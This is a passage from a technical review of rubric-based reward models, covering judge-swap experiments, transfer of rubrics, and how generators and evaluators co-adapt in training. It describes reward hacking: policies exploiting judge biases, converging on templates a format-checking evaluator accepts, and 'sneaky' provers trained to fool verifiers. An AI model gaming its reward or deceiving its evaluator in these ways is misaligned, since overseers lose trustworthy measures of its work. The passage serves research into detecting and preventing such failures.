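Training increased the average length of the rubrics' criteria from 57 characters to 112. The share of criteria that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the rubric before training had five equally weighted criteria about method and explanation. After training, it put 80% of the weight on whether the response gave the correct answer, 144.

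Li and colleagues explain that a judge with 1.7 billion parameters can look for a number more reliably than follow a proof. The rubric does part of the judge's work in advance, but if the rubric generator works out the wrong number, the judge will penalise correct answers. The wording can also be careless without lowering the reward. Halfway through training, the criterion for the rectangle described the area as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which gives 144 or 288 depending on the order of operations. The criterion also stated 144, so the ambiguity would not affect a judge that only looks for the number.

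A writing task shows a different kind of adaptation. The prompt asked for a summary about AI in software development with three titled paragraphs, a keyword used twice in each and two forbidden words. The untrained rubric gave half of its weight to these formal requirements and half to audience, content and flow, while the trained rubric gave the formal requirements 80%. Li and colleagues attribute the change to the small judge, which can check constraints more reliably than content. Users' priorities hadn't changed, and a stronger judge that could assess content would still have to apply the weights that suited the weaker one.

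### Testing rubrics with other judges

To see whether the rubrics worked only with their training judge, Li and colleagues froze the rubric generator and gave its rubrics to three other judges. They tested these judges on RewardBench 2 and on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to difficult questions. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 with rubrics from Qwen3-8B before and after training, followed by the gains in percentage points.

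| Judge | Before | After | Gain | Gain without Ties | JudgeBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (training judge) | 26.2% | 46.0% | +19.8 | +14.4 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% | +22.7 | +14.9 | +15.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 43.9% | +3.4 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 28.7% | −1.4 | +0.8 | +11.1 |

RewardBench 2's "Ties" subset, one of six, contains questions with several correct answers. Scores on it changed much more than scores on the others, and it accounts for all of OLMo's gain. Averaged over the other five subsets, the trained rubrics helped the two Qwen judges by about 15 points and the other two judges by almost nothing. Ability doesn't explain this difference, since OLMo and Qwen3-8B did about equally well with the untrained rubrics.

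Mistral's gain on JudgeBench is an exception, but its accuracy rose from 24.6% to only 35.7%, still below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. Ties between the two scores probably count as errors. If so, part of the gain may come from rubrics that spread the scores apart, which the training reward encourages.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers can use the rubric generator with other judges without retraining it. The RewardBench 2 results support this for a larger judge from the same family, but only weakly for judges from other families. The rubric generator is a Qwen model, so the family pattern could come from the training judge or from a style that Qwen models share. Training the same rubric generator with an OLMo judge would help to separate these explanations.

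Within the Qwen family, the experiments come close to measuring a transfer gap. Li and colleagues also trained a rubric generator with Qwen3-8B as the judge, and it scored 59.5% on RewardBench 2. They probably tested it with that same judge. If so, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with rubrics from the generator trained with the smaller judge, at 62.4%, and training with the smaller judge caused no loss.

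Li and colleagues also tried training with five small judges from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They report that every version beat the single-judge rubrics with every test judge, but their results table contradicts this. With OLMo-3-7B as the test judge, two of the three versions scored 38.3% and 39.5% on RewardBench 2, below both the single-judge rubrics (43.9%) and the untrained ones (40.5%). The third version beat the single-judge rubrics on both RewardBench 2 (45.1%) and JudgeBench (47.4% compared with 39.7%).

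The two weaker versions averaged the judges' score margins, so one judge could dominate. If one judge separates the answers by 0.9 and the other four by zero, the average margin is 0.18, the same as when all five separate them by 0.18. The third version instead counted how many judges scored the preferred answer higher, which would be one in the first case and five in the second, and added a penalty for disagreement. That may explain its better results, although one of the weaker versions also gave some reward for agreement.

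### A shared bank of criteria

The frozen rubric bank from *Support Vector Rubrics* raised the scores of five judges on RubricBench, a set of pairs that people chose because their surface features mislead judges. GPT-OSS-120B, which had helped to build the bank, gained 27.6 points. The other four gained between 18.7 and 24.2 points, and their average rose from 57.9% without rubrics to 80.1% with the bank.

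The method differs from *EVOLM* in ways that may help its rubrics transfer. GPT-OSS-120B proposes criteria that separate the chosen answer from the rejected one in preference pairs. It then applies each criterion to pairs of answers, and a small network learns which criteria suit a prompt and how much to weight each. All prompts share a bank of about 1,000 criteria, and the judge applies six of them to each prompt, whereas *EVOLM*'s rubric generator writes a new rubric for each question. Sharing a bank probably makes the rubrics less likely to include a phrase that sways the judge on only one question.

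The learned weights also carried over to the other judges. With the training judge, replacing them with equal weights lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%. The weights came from GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts, but the bank still helped the other judges, so the weights can't reflect only that model's habits.

Still, the experimenters changed the judge only on RubricBench, and the bank's large advantage there doesn't extend to their other tests. Across twelve parts of three general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without rubrics and 87.2% with the bank. With the bank, its safety score fell from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2.

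Every judge that uses the rubric bank inherits its gaps. In one case, a user asked for a revised personal statement. One answer gave four bullet points of advice, and the other gave the revised text. The bank favoured the advice for its clear structure because it had no criterion for whether an answer did what the user asked. *Support Vector Rubrics* acknowledges that the bank also inherits the training judge's systematic biases.

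### Changing who writes the rubric

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* reversed the test by keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changing the model that wrote the rubrics. The rubric writers were prompted rather than trained. The judge then compared pairs of images made from the same text prompt.

| Rubric writer | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% |
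| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% |

Gemini did best with its own rubrics, which raised its score by 3.3 points. The weaker Qwen model's rubrics still raised it by 1.6 points, or 48% of that gain, slightly less than the "more than half" that *Auto-Rubric as Reward* claims. Rubrics from another model family can therefore help a judge.

It is less clear that Gemini benefited from reading its own wording. Gemini may write better rubrics, in which case GPT-5 would also judge best with them. The differences are also small. In a separate run, Gemini with its own rubrics scored 78.3%, which is 0.9 points below the figure in the table and equal to GPT-5's. The paper argues that these results rule out co-adaptation between rubric writer and judge. But no writer here was trained against the judge, so co-adaptation could not develop.

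The judge also kept most of its own bias when given a rubric, since a rubric lists what to look for but leaves the judge to decide whether it is there. When the images swapped places, Gemini's accuracy fell by 30.2 points without a rubric and 27.8 points with one. Adding human-labelled examples, with reasons for each preference, reduced the drop to 8.9 points.

### Trained rubric generators in an unfamiliar setting

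*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results for trained rubric generators. It compares rubrics from three published generators, RubricRM, RubricARM and RubricARROW, with rubrics written by prompting DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-4.1-mini applied all the rubrics and gave every criterion equal weight.

| Test set | Prompted rubrics | Trained rubric generators |
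|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 63.0% | 65.4–66.8% |
| Difficult chat (RewardBench) | 73.3% | 71.6–78.0% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 65.4% | 65.9–69.2% |
| Coding (JudgeBench) | 67.1% | 66.4–68.5% |
| Knowledge (JudgeBench) | 67.5% | 53.9–58.6% |
| Reasoning (JudgeBench) | 62.1% | 57.4–58.7% |
| Mathematics (JudgeBench) | 75.6% | 66.1–70.0% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 79.6% | 64.0–67.3% |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 86.1% | 67.9–76.7% |
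| Average | 71.1% | 65.1–67.7% |

The trained rubric generators did as well or better on most of the chat and code tests, but lost 3 to 18 points on the others. We would expect this if their training had taught them what matters in ordinary conversation but little about checking difficult facts.

The change of judge may have contributed, but the experiment can't show how much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be better at mathematics than the models behind the trained rubric generators, and a rubric for a mathematics problem is better if its writer can solve the problem. Equal weights could also discard what a rubric generator learned about how much each check should count. For example, the check for 144 in *EVOLM*'s rectangle rubric would count for a third of the score instead of 80%.

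*Support Vector Rubrics* more directly tests a change of judge for one of these systems, RubricARM, whose rubric generator and judge were trained together. The two scored 48.6% on RubricBench. When GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, applied the same rubrics, accuracy rose to 52.0%, so the rubrics were usable without RubricARM's own judge. But they lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, which was 55.2% without any rubric and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself.

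### Improving an answer and making it worse

All of these tests use existing answers, but a rubric can rank existing answers well without being a good guide to improving them. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this by changing an answer as little as possible to make it pass every criterion in one rubric, then measuring how its score on another rubric changed. They also did the reverse, changing the answer to make it fail every criterion.

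Let $C^g$ be a rubric from a language model and $C^*$ a rubric from experts. If $n$ is the number of expert criteria that the original answer passes, $n^+$ the number it passes after the improving edit, and $N$ the total, then the transfer is

$$Q^+(C^g \to C^*) = \frac{n^+ - n}{N - n}$$

This is the share of the missing expert criteria that the answer gains by satisfying the generated rubric. The worsening edit leaves the answer passing $n^-$ expert criteria, and the corresponding measure is $Q^- = (n - n^-)/n$. Either edit can also be made using the expert rubric and measured on the generated one.

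GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert rubrics for each question, and also made the edits. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 wrote the alternative rubrics from the questions alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored all the answers three times, and the majority verdict counted.

Making an answer worse by either rubric substantially lowered its score on the other. Improvements carried over much less. Passing all of Qwen's criteria gave no improvement on the expert rubrics, and passing all of Opus-5's gave a small but statistically significant one. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that, for these questions and answers, the generated rubrics are mainly useful for detecting drops in quality.

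Four earlier measures, such as the similarity of the criteria and the correlation between scores, didn't reveal the difference. The generated rubrics mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few of the differences between the three models were significant.

A simple example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Suppose the expert rubric and the generated rubric each have ten criteria, six of which are shared. A good answer passes all six shared criteria, one of the four expert-only criteria, and two of the four generated-only criteria, so its expert score is seven. To pass the whole generated rubric, it must meet two more generated-only criteria, which add nothing to the expert score, so $Q^+$ is zero. To fail the whole generated rubric, it must fail the six shared criteria. The expert score then falls from seven to one, so $Q^-$ is 6/7, or 86%.

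Strong models probably make this pattern more common in real cases. A good answer already meets the criteria that everyone thinks of. The criteria it fails are ones the answering model missed, and a rubric-writing model with similar training may miss them too. A weaker starting answer would fail some of the shared criteria, so improving it against one rubric should also raise its score on the other.

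The experiment is a limited test of learned scorers. All three rubric writers worked from prompts, and none had been trained against a judge. The expert rubrics may also leave out real improvements that the generated rubrics reward. Editing an answer to satisfy a list of criteria is also weaker optimization than reinforcement learning, which can search many thousands of answers for whatever scores well.

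### Why ranking can transfer when optimisation doesn't

Yang and colleagues describe the difference between ranking answers and training on them mathematically. They consider an ideal training run in which the policy $\pi$ learns to satisfy a rubric $r$ completely while changing as little as possible. They prove that the average quality of its answers is then

$$\mu(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, g(x, y) \;\big|\; y \text{ satisfies } r \,\big]$$

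where $g$ is an independent measure of quality. The trained policy is as good as the original policy's answers that satisfied the rubric. A test on fixed pairs measures something else, which is how often the better of two existing answers gets the higher score. Neither answer needs to satisfy the whole rubric.

A judge decides whether an answer meets a criterion, and its errors matter more as training goes on. Suppose a judge passes every answer that meets a criterion and, by mistake, 5% of those that don't. If 80% of the answers in a test set meet the criterion, the mistakes are 1% of all answers, and about 99% of the answers that pass do meet it. If the criterion is hard and only 5% of the policy's answers meet it, the judge passes those 5% and, by mistake, another 4.75% of all answers, so almost half of the answers it rewards don't meet the criterion.

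A second judge with the same error rate but different errors would agree with about 99% of the passes in the first case and only 54% in the second, even though neither the judges nor the rubric changed. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it makes high-reward answers more common, whether or not they deserve the reward. A judge from the same family as the first might share its errors and agree with far more than 54%, which would hide the problem.

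A rubric can do well in a judge-swap test and still be a poor target for training, because the test uses ordinary answers, on which capable judges mostly agree. Training moves the policy towards unusual answers, on which they don't. *EVOLM*'s rubrics improved policies that had no part in the rubrics' training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9% over twelve benchmarks with these rubrics and 45.7% with GPT-4.1's. But the scores still came from Qwen3-1.7B, the judge the rubrics were trained with, so this test changed the generator but not the evaluator. *Support Vector Rubrics* didn't train any policies.

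In *EVOLM*, Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with judges of different sizes and found that accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to training.

| Judge | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0% |

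Rubric accuracy tripled from the smallest judge to the largest, but the resulting policies scored within 3 points of one another, in no clear order. A Skywork reward model, which replaced both rubric and judge, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced the worst policy, at 59.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization.

The policy average may also not be sensitive enough to show what the rubrics contributed. In one version without a reward for correct format, only 23% of the rubrics were still well formed late in training, yet its policy averaged 69.5%, higher than that of any version in the table. If malformed rubrics don't lower the policy's scores on these benchmarks, small differences between judges wouldn't show up in those scores either.

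Yang and colleagues offer more hopeful evidence, because they chose their rubrics with training in mind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes a criterion, writes some answers that meet it and some that don't, and keeps the criterion only if the answers that meet it are better. The choice therefore doesn't depend on how sensible the criterion sounds. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to benchmark rubrics. Two language models identified the better rubric 15% to 72% of the time when they read the rubrics, and 65% to 91% of the time when they compared answers written to satisfy each one.

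The resulting rubrics also worked as a training target with a judge that hadn't selected them. When GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 29.1 to 38.5, compared with 31.9 using ordinary prompted rubrics. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-4B, which scored 44.0 against 42.2. However, GPT-4.1 judged the final answers and is from the same family as the judge that supplied the rewards, so some of the improvement could be in qualities that only GPT-4.1 models score highly.

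## How do a generator and an evaluator adapt to each other during training?

The judge swaps described so far changed one member of a generator-evaluator pair after training. Reinforcement learning updates the generator during training, and some methods retrain the evaluator at the same time. Whether retraining the evaluator improves the generator's answers depends largely on what the evaluator learns from.

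### When the evaluator stays fixed

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The model finds out whether it has succeeded only when the game ends, which can take up to 30 actions. To score individual actions, Choudhury had the model, or policy, play thousands of games, recorded how often it won after taking a given action in a given situation, and then trained a process reward model to predict those win rates. The scores therefore depend on the policy that played the games. An action that leads to a difficult position gets a low score if that policy usually loses from there, even if a better policy would win.

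Choudhury then froze the process reward model and trained the policy to prefer the actions it scored highly. With a process reward model fitted to 10,000 games, the policy's success rate reached 82% and then began falling towards 70% after about 400 training steps. The reward on validation data kept rising throughout, even as the success rate fell.

Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose too. In the earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, scores from a second reward model, trained on the other half of the data, did stop rising. A second reward model can expose errors that only the first makes, but not errors that both learn from the same kind of data.

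One possible cause is that 10,000 games were too few, so Choudhury fitted another process reward model to 70,000 games. The success curves for that model compare two loss functions, which performed about equally well. They don't show how much the extra games delayed the decline, because they include no matching reward curve and no run with less data.

Refitting the process reward model helped more visibly. In the main experiment, Choudhury trained the policy until its success rate levelled off, had the improved policy play new games, fitted a new process reward model to them and repeated the cycle. Success on 134 unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1%, although the last gain was only three games. Each new process reward model was trained on real wins and losses, which could correct the previous model's errors.

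*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed answers but usually worse for training policies. It also found a similar decline in creative writing. Policies trained against reasoning judges lost an average of 130 rating points between their best and last snapshots, compared with 60 for policies trained against judges that gave only a verdict. The paper also compared versions of one reasoning judge saved at several stages of its own training. The judge's accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 steps, but training against the version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than training against the final version.

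A judge's random mistakes do less harm in training than bias does. A judge that is wrong on 20% of pairs at random can be better for training than one that is wrong on only 10% but always overrates stories with a certain opening, because a policy can learn to use that opening in every story. Something similar happened in one run with a judge that gave only a verdict, where 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated snapshot had the same first line.

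Larger policies also peaked sooner against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but the experimenters didn't identify the cause.

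The gold-standard judge that produced these ratings also gives bare verdicts, so it may share preferences with the bare-verdict judges it is used to assess. When a larger model compared stories from the two kinds of policy as a check, it preferred the policy trained against a bare-verdict judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that bare-verdict judges lead to better writing.

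### When both learn to agree

If developers have no answer key, they can reward the generator and the evaluator for agreeing. A simple game shows the risk. The generator either solves the problem or fills in a template, and the evaluator checks either the reasoning or the format. Both get 1 point if the evaluator accepts the answer. The generator loses 0.2 points if it solves the problem, and the evaluator loses 0.2 points if it checks the reasoning. The generator's payoff comes first in each cell.

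| | Evaluator checks the reasoning | Evaluator checks the format |
|---|---|---|
| Generator solves the problem | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.2, 0 |
| Generator fills in a template | 0, −0.2 | 1, 1 |

The game between the generator and the evaluator has two stable outcomes. In one, the generator solves problems and the evaluator checks reasoning. In the other, the generator fills in templates and the evaluator checks format. Both are stable because neither player gains by switching alone. The evaluator accepts every answer in both cases, so you can't tell from a high agreement rate which outcome training has reached.

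The outcome of training depends on how the generator and evaluator behave at the start. If the evaluator checks the reasoning with probability $p$, the generator's average reward is $p - 0.2$ for solving the problem and $1 - p$ for using the template, so solving gives a higher reward only if $p$ is above 0.6. Likewise, checking gives the evaluator a higher reward only if the generator solves the problem with probability above 0.6. If both start by choosing each option half the time, both do better by moving towards the easy outcome, where the generator uses the template and the evaluator doesn't check the reasoning.

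A few labels can help. Suppose an answer key decides the generator's reward on a share $\lambda$ of the problems, and the template always fails there. Solving then pays better if

$$\lambda + (1 - \lambda)(2p - 1) > 0.2$$

Labeling 10% of the problems lowers the threshold for $p$ from 0.60 to about 0.56, and labeling 20% lowers it to 0.50. But if the evaluator already checks only the format ($p = 0$), the generator gains nothing by switching until labels cover more than 60% of the problems. A small set of labels is therefore much more useful at the start of training than after the evaluator has come to check only the format.

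*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model answers each problem many times, and the only reward is for answers that match its most common one. Late in training, only about 40% of the rewards were correct according to the answer key, because the model had become confident in wrong answers to difficult problems.

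TTRL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH500 from 67.5% to 72.8% but lowered it on AIME25, a set of harder competition problems, from 7.8% to 3.3%. The chance of finding at least one correct answer to an AIME25 problem in 16 attempts fell from 31.6% to 17.6%. Rewarding agreement probably helped on the easier problems because the most common answer was usually right, but strengthened common mistakes on the harder ones.

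### Making the checks more varied

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-CoE*, try to prevent this kind of false agreement by training one model both to answer science questions and to write strategies for checking the answers, such as working backwards from a result to the quantities given in the question. A fixed outside judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, applies every strategy to every solution and returns a pass or a fail. In the first stage, rewards are based on an answer key for 4,000 questions. The second stage uses up to 30,000 questions without answers and rewards each solution according to the share of strategies it passes. To score the strategies in this stage, the method treats solutions that pass at least 80% of them as correct.

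He et al. argue that rewarding consensus alone can fail. If a strategy were rewarded just for passing solutions, the best strategy would be trivial, such as checking that the solution states a final answer. Once every strategy passes every solution, all solutions get the same reward and the solver can't learn which are better.

The consensus reward in their method is harder to exploit than this simplified one. A strategy earns points only by rejecting solutions outside the high-consensus group, so one that accepts everything earns none. A more serious problem occurs when most strategies accept a wrong answer, because a new strategy can then earn the full consensus reward by accepting that answer and rejecting the correct one.

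Their remedy is a *geometric reward*. An embedding model turns the text of each strategy into a list of numbers, which gives it a position in space. A strategy earns extra reward for lying close to the average position of the group, which discourages irrelevant checks, and for lying in a different direction from the others, which discourages repetition:

$$r_j^{\text{ver}} = r_j^{\text{con}} + 0.5\, r_j^{\text{rel}} + 0.5\, r_j^{\text{div}}$$

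The three terms are consensus, closeness to the average, and diversity. To explain the value of diversity, He and colleagues use the variance of an average of $M$ verdicts, each wrong with probability $\epsilon$, whose errors have correlation $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\epsilon(1 - \epsilon)}{M}\big[1 + (M - 1)\rho\big]$$

If 16 strategies are each wrong 20% of the time, their average verdict has a standard deviation of 0.10 when their errors are independent and 0.29 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding strategies therefore helps little if they make the same mistakes.

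However, two strategies can differ in wording and still share errors. The same judge applies all of them, so an error in its physics knowledge could affect both a unit check and a reverse calculation. The formula also describes how much the average verdict varies, not whether it is right. If the strategies tend to accept a particular wrong answer, adding more of them makes the judge more likely to accept it.

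In an ablation, the geometric reward did better than consensus alone on every benchmark. Removing the labelled first stage hurt performance more, leaving the model below its starting point on several benchmarks, as we would expect from the game. The full method raised Qwen3-8B from 61.6% to 65.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of eight questions out of 198, and from 63.2% to 64.3% on the much larger MMLU-Pro.

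### Collapses despite an answer key

Training can collapse even when the standard is reliable. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Software tests determined which programs were correct. Both roles were rewarded for matching the test results, not for agreeing with each other. *V1* still describes two ways in which training can fail.

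In the first, the verifier gives every program a middling score. It rates each program in a pair from 0 to 1, and its reward depends on how close each score $v_i$ is to the test result $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$r_{\text{verif}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in \{A, B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is the *sparsity threshold*, which equals 1 if the score is within 0.2 of the test result and 0 otherwise. Without it, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. If a program has a 70% chance of being correct, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, only 0.2 more than a score of 0.5. A verifier whose guesses are close to chance gains almost nothing by giving a confident score. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the advantage of scoring this program 1 grows to 0.7.

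The second failure is the *empty-solution loop*. If the verifier trains on pairs of two incorrect programs, the generator can start to produce empty or obviously broken programs, which are easy to recognise as incorrect. The generator gets no reward for an empty program because it fails the tests. But the generator and verifier share the same weights, so updates that improve the verifier's score can also change what the generator writes. This may be how the loop begins.

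*V1* prevents the loop by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. As a result, the verifier is never trained on pairs of wrong programs, even though it will have to compare many such pairs when few of the 16 candidates are correct.

### When the two work against each other

Developers can also reward the evaluator for finding faults in the generator's answers. Generative adversarial networks, which researchers introduced in 2014 to produce images, work similarly. One network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The two networks can keep changing in response to each other without converging.

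The same can happen with text. Suppose an evaluator has learned to penalise invented citations, so the generator stops inventing them and starts skipping steps in its arguments. Developers then retrain the evaluator on the latest answers. Under the update formula of Razin and colleagues, a preference pair changes a reward model only through the differences between its two answers, so a pair with no invented citations does nothing to maintain the penalty. An evaluator trained from scratch on such pairs never learns the penalty, and one that continues training can lose it as other updates change the same weights. The generator can then go back to inventing citations.

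Testing each evaluator on the latest answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would have just trained on that generator and would judge its answers well. One remedy is to keep training on answers from earlier generators, as Choudhury does in a variant that learns from expert demonstrations.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of adversarial training for language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers used an answer key to determine which solutions were correct,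 so neither the provers nor the verifier could change the standard.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to open-ended text in *RLAC*. A critic reads an answer and names its most likely fault, such as a factual error or an input that a program can't handle. An outside validator then checks whether the fault is real, and both the generator and the critic learn from the result. If the validator is reliable, the critic can't earn a reward by inventing faults. The method improved factual accuracy and program correctness.

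Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, had no such validator for their medical questions. They trained a policy and a rubric generator side by side, using two sets of adapter weights on one base model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers against the rubrics. The policy earned its average score, while the rubric generator earned an equal mixture of four rewards:

- *Discrimination* is the standard deviation of the scores that a rubric gives to different answers.
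- *Diversity* is high if the criteria within a rubric differ in meaning.
- *Alignment* is the similarity between the rubric and a reference rubric.
- *Constructiveness* is how much an answer's score on the reference rubric rises after the policy revises it using the new rubric.

The discrimination reward creates the opposition, because a rubric that every answer satisfies earns nothing from it. If a rubric has one criterion and two of four answers meet it, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5. It falls to 0.43 if three answers meet the criterion and to zero if all four do. As the policy improves, the rubric generator has to find new weaknesses. But it can also earn this reward with an irrelevant criterion, such as whether the answer contains a table, if half of the answers meet it. Only alignment and constructiveness connect the rubric to an outside standard.

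Ding and colleagues also tried a version without reference rubrics. It dropped the alignment reward and measured constructiveness on the new rubric, so a rubric that calls for a table can earn a reward when the policy adds a table. The accompanying table compares the results for Qwen3-4B. The training questions came from HealthBench, but the test used different questions.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
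|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Imitation, then fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| Imitation, then *EvoRubrics* without references | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |
| Imitation, then *EvoRubrics* with references | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |

Without reference rubrics, the policy gained 11.5 points over the base model on HealthBench but did worse than the base model on the other three tests. Much of the loss came earlier, during imitation training, which accounted for 10.4 of the 14.3 points lost on RaR-Medicine. Training on fixed reference rubrics led to similar losses, so they can be explained without assuming that the policy and rubric generator drifted together toward their own standard of quality. Reference rubrics made a large difference when both models learned, which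 suggests that *EvoRubrics* depends on this outside standard as well as on the opposition between the two models.

The rubric generator trained without references also did little better than guessing on another benchmark, RubricBench. It chose the better answer in 51.0% of pairs, compared with 48.9% before training and 50% for guessing. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used the same judge for training and testing, so some of the gain on HealthBench may reflect that judge's preferences.

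### Is a moving evaluator better than a frozen one?

The strongest numbers in favour of joint training come from Li and colleagues, who designed a method to correct the false agreement they had found in TTRL. One model acts as both generator and verifier, and it has no answer key. The method handles each problem according to how often the model's most common answer occurs:

- If that answer makes up at least 60% of the attempts, the method treats it as correct and trains both roles on it.
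- If it makes up less than 40%, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The method keeps the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks, or skips the problem if there is none.
- In between, the method trains the generator on the most common answer and doesn't use the verifier.

Qwen3-4B-Base scored 18.2% on AIME25 when the generator and verifier both learned, but only 9.8% when the verifier was frozen. Freezing the verifier also reduced the model's chance of finding a correct answer in 16 attempts from 47.0% to 28.8%, and lowered its scores on the other four benchmarks in this comparison. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% during training, while the learning verifier's fell to a very low level.

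The frozen verifier's weights never changed, so its rising error rate must have come from changes in the answers it judged. This is direct evidence that a policy can move away from its evaluator during a single run. But the rise may not be purely a transfer gap, because the later answers may also have been harder to judge. Measuring the gap would require running both verifiers on the same late answers.

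The generator's accuracy may also drop because freezing the verifier removes practice at verification, along with the up-to-date verdicts. Generator and verifier share their weights when both learn, so this practice may improve the model's own problem solving. *V1* suggests that the practice matters. Its jointly trained model scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three programming benchmarks than a model trained only to write programs, even without using the verifier to choose among the results and with half as many attempts at each problem.

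*V1* also includes a fairer test of fresh data, in which both versions of the model practised verification. One version learned from the programs it was currently writing, and the other from programs the base model had written before training. The version trained on current programs did better on all three benchmarks. This supports training the evaluator on the generator's latest outputs as the generator changes, at least when tests decide what is correct.

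Ding and colleagues found a smaller benefit with separate adapter weights. The policy scored between 29.1% and 34.5% on HealthBench when they froze the rubric generator or removed any one of its rewards, compared with 36.6% for the full method. The policy trained with the frozen generator still did better than the one trained with fixed reference rubrics. But the frozen generator wrote rubrics for each question and shared a base model with the policy, so this result doesn't show that fixed criteria written by someone else would work equally well.

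### Do they settle on shared blind spots?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about joint training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, they say that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". To test this, an experimenter would need to use an independent standard to check the answers that the generator and evaluator agree on, and see whether their shared errors persist or grow.

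The TTRL experiment comes closest to measuring this. Its evaluator is the policy's own majority vote, so the two always change together, and a check against the answer key showed that more than half of the rewards late in training went to wrong answers. The evidence from *Sci-CoE* and *EvoRubrics* is less direct. *Sci-CoE* shows mathematically that a simplified reward permits a collapse, and its benchmark results are consistent with one, but benchmark scores don't show which errors the generator and evaluator share. *EvoRubrics* lists the amplification of shared biases as a risk, but the losses in its table have other plausible explanations.

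The frozen-verifier experiment suggests the opposite, since joint training lowered the verifier's error rate. But the errors that matter most here are blind spots, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. These remained an important part of the problem, since Li and colleagues report a false-positive ratio of about 0.6 even after they penalized such mistakes more heavily. That ratio could mean that the verifier accepted 60% of wrong answers, or that 60% of its errors were false positives.

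These results support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues make, that a generator and evaluator can settle on the same errors if the reward comes from their agreement and they start with too little reliable information. The experiments don't establish that this happens often, and the methods that test both roles against real outcomes give some reason to think joint training can reduce errors.

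### Swapping partners between training runs

Research on games offers a way to measure how closely two learners have adapted to each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same pair of agents several times from different random starting points. They then had the first agent from one run play with the second agent from another. If $\bar{D}$ is the average score with the original partner and $\bar{O}$ the average with partners from other runs, the proportional loss is

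$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

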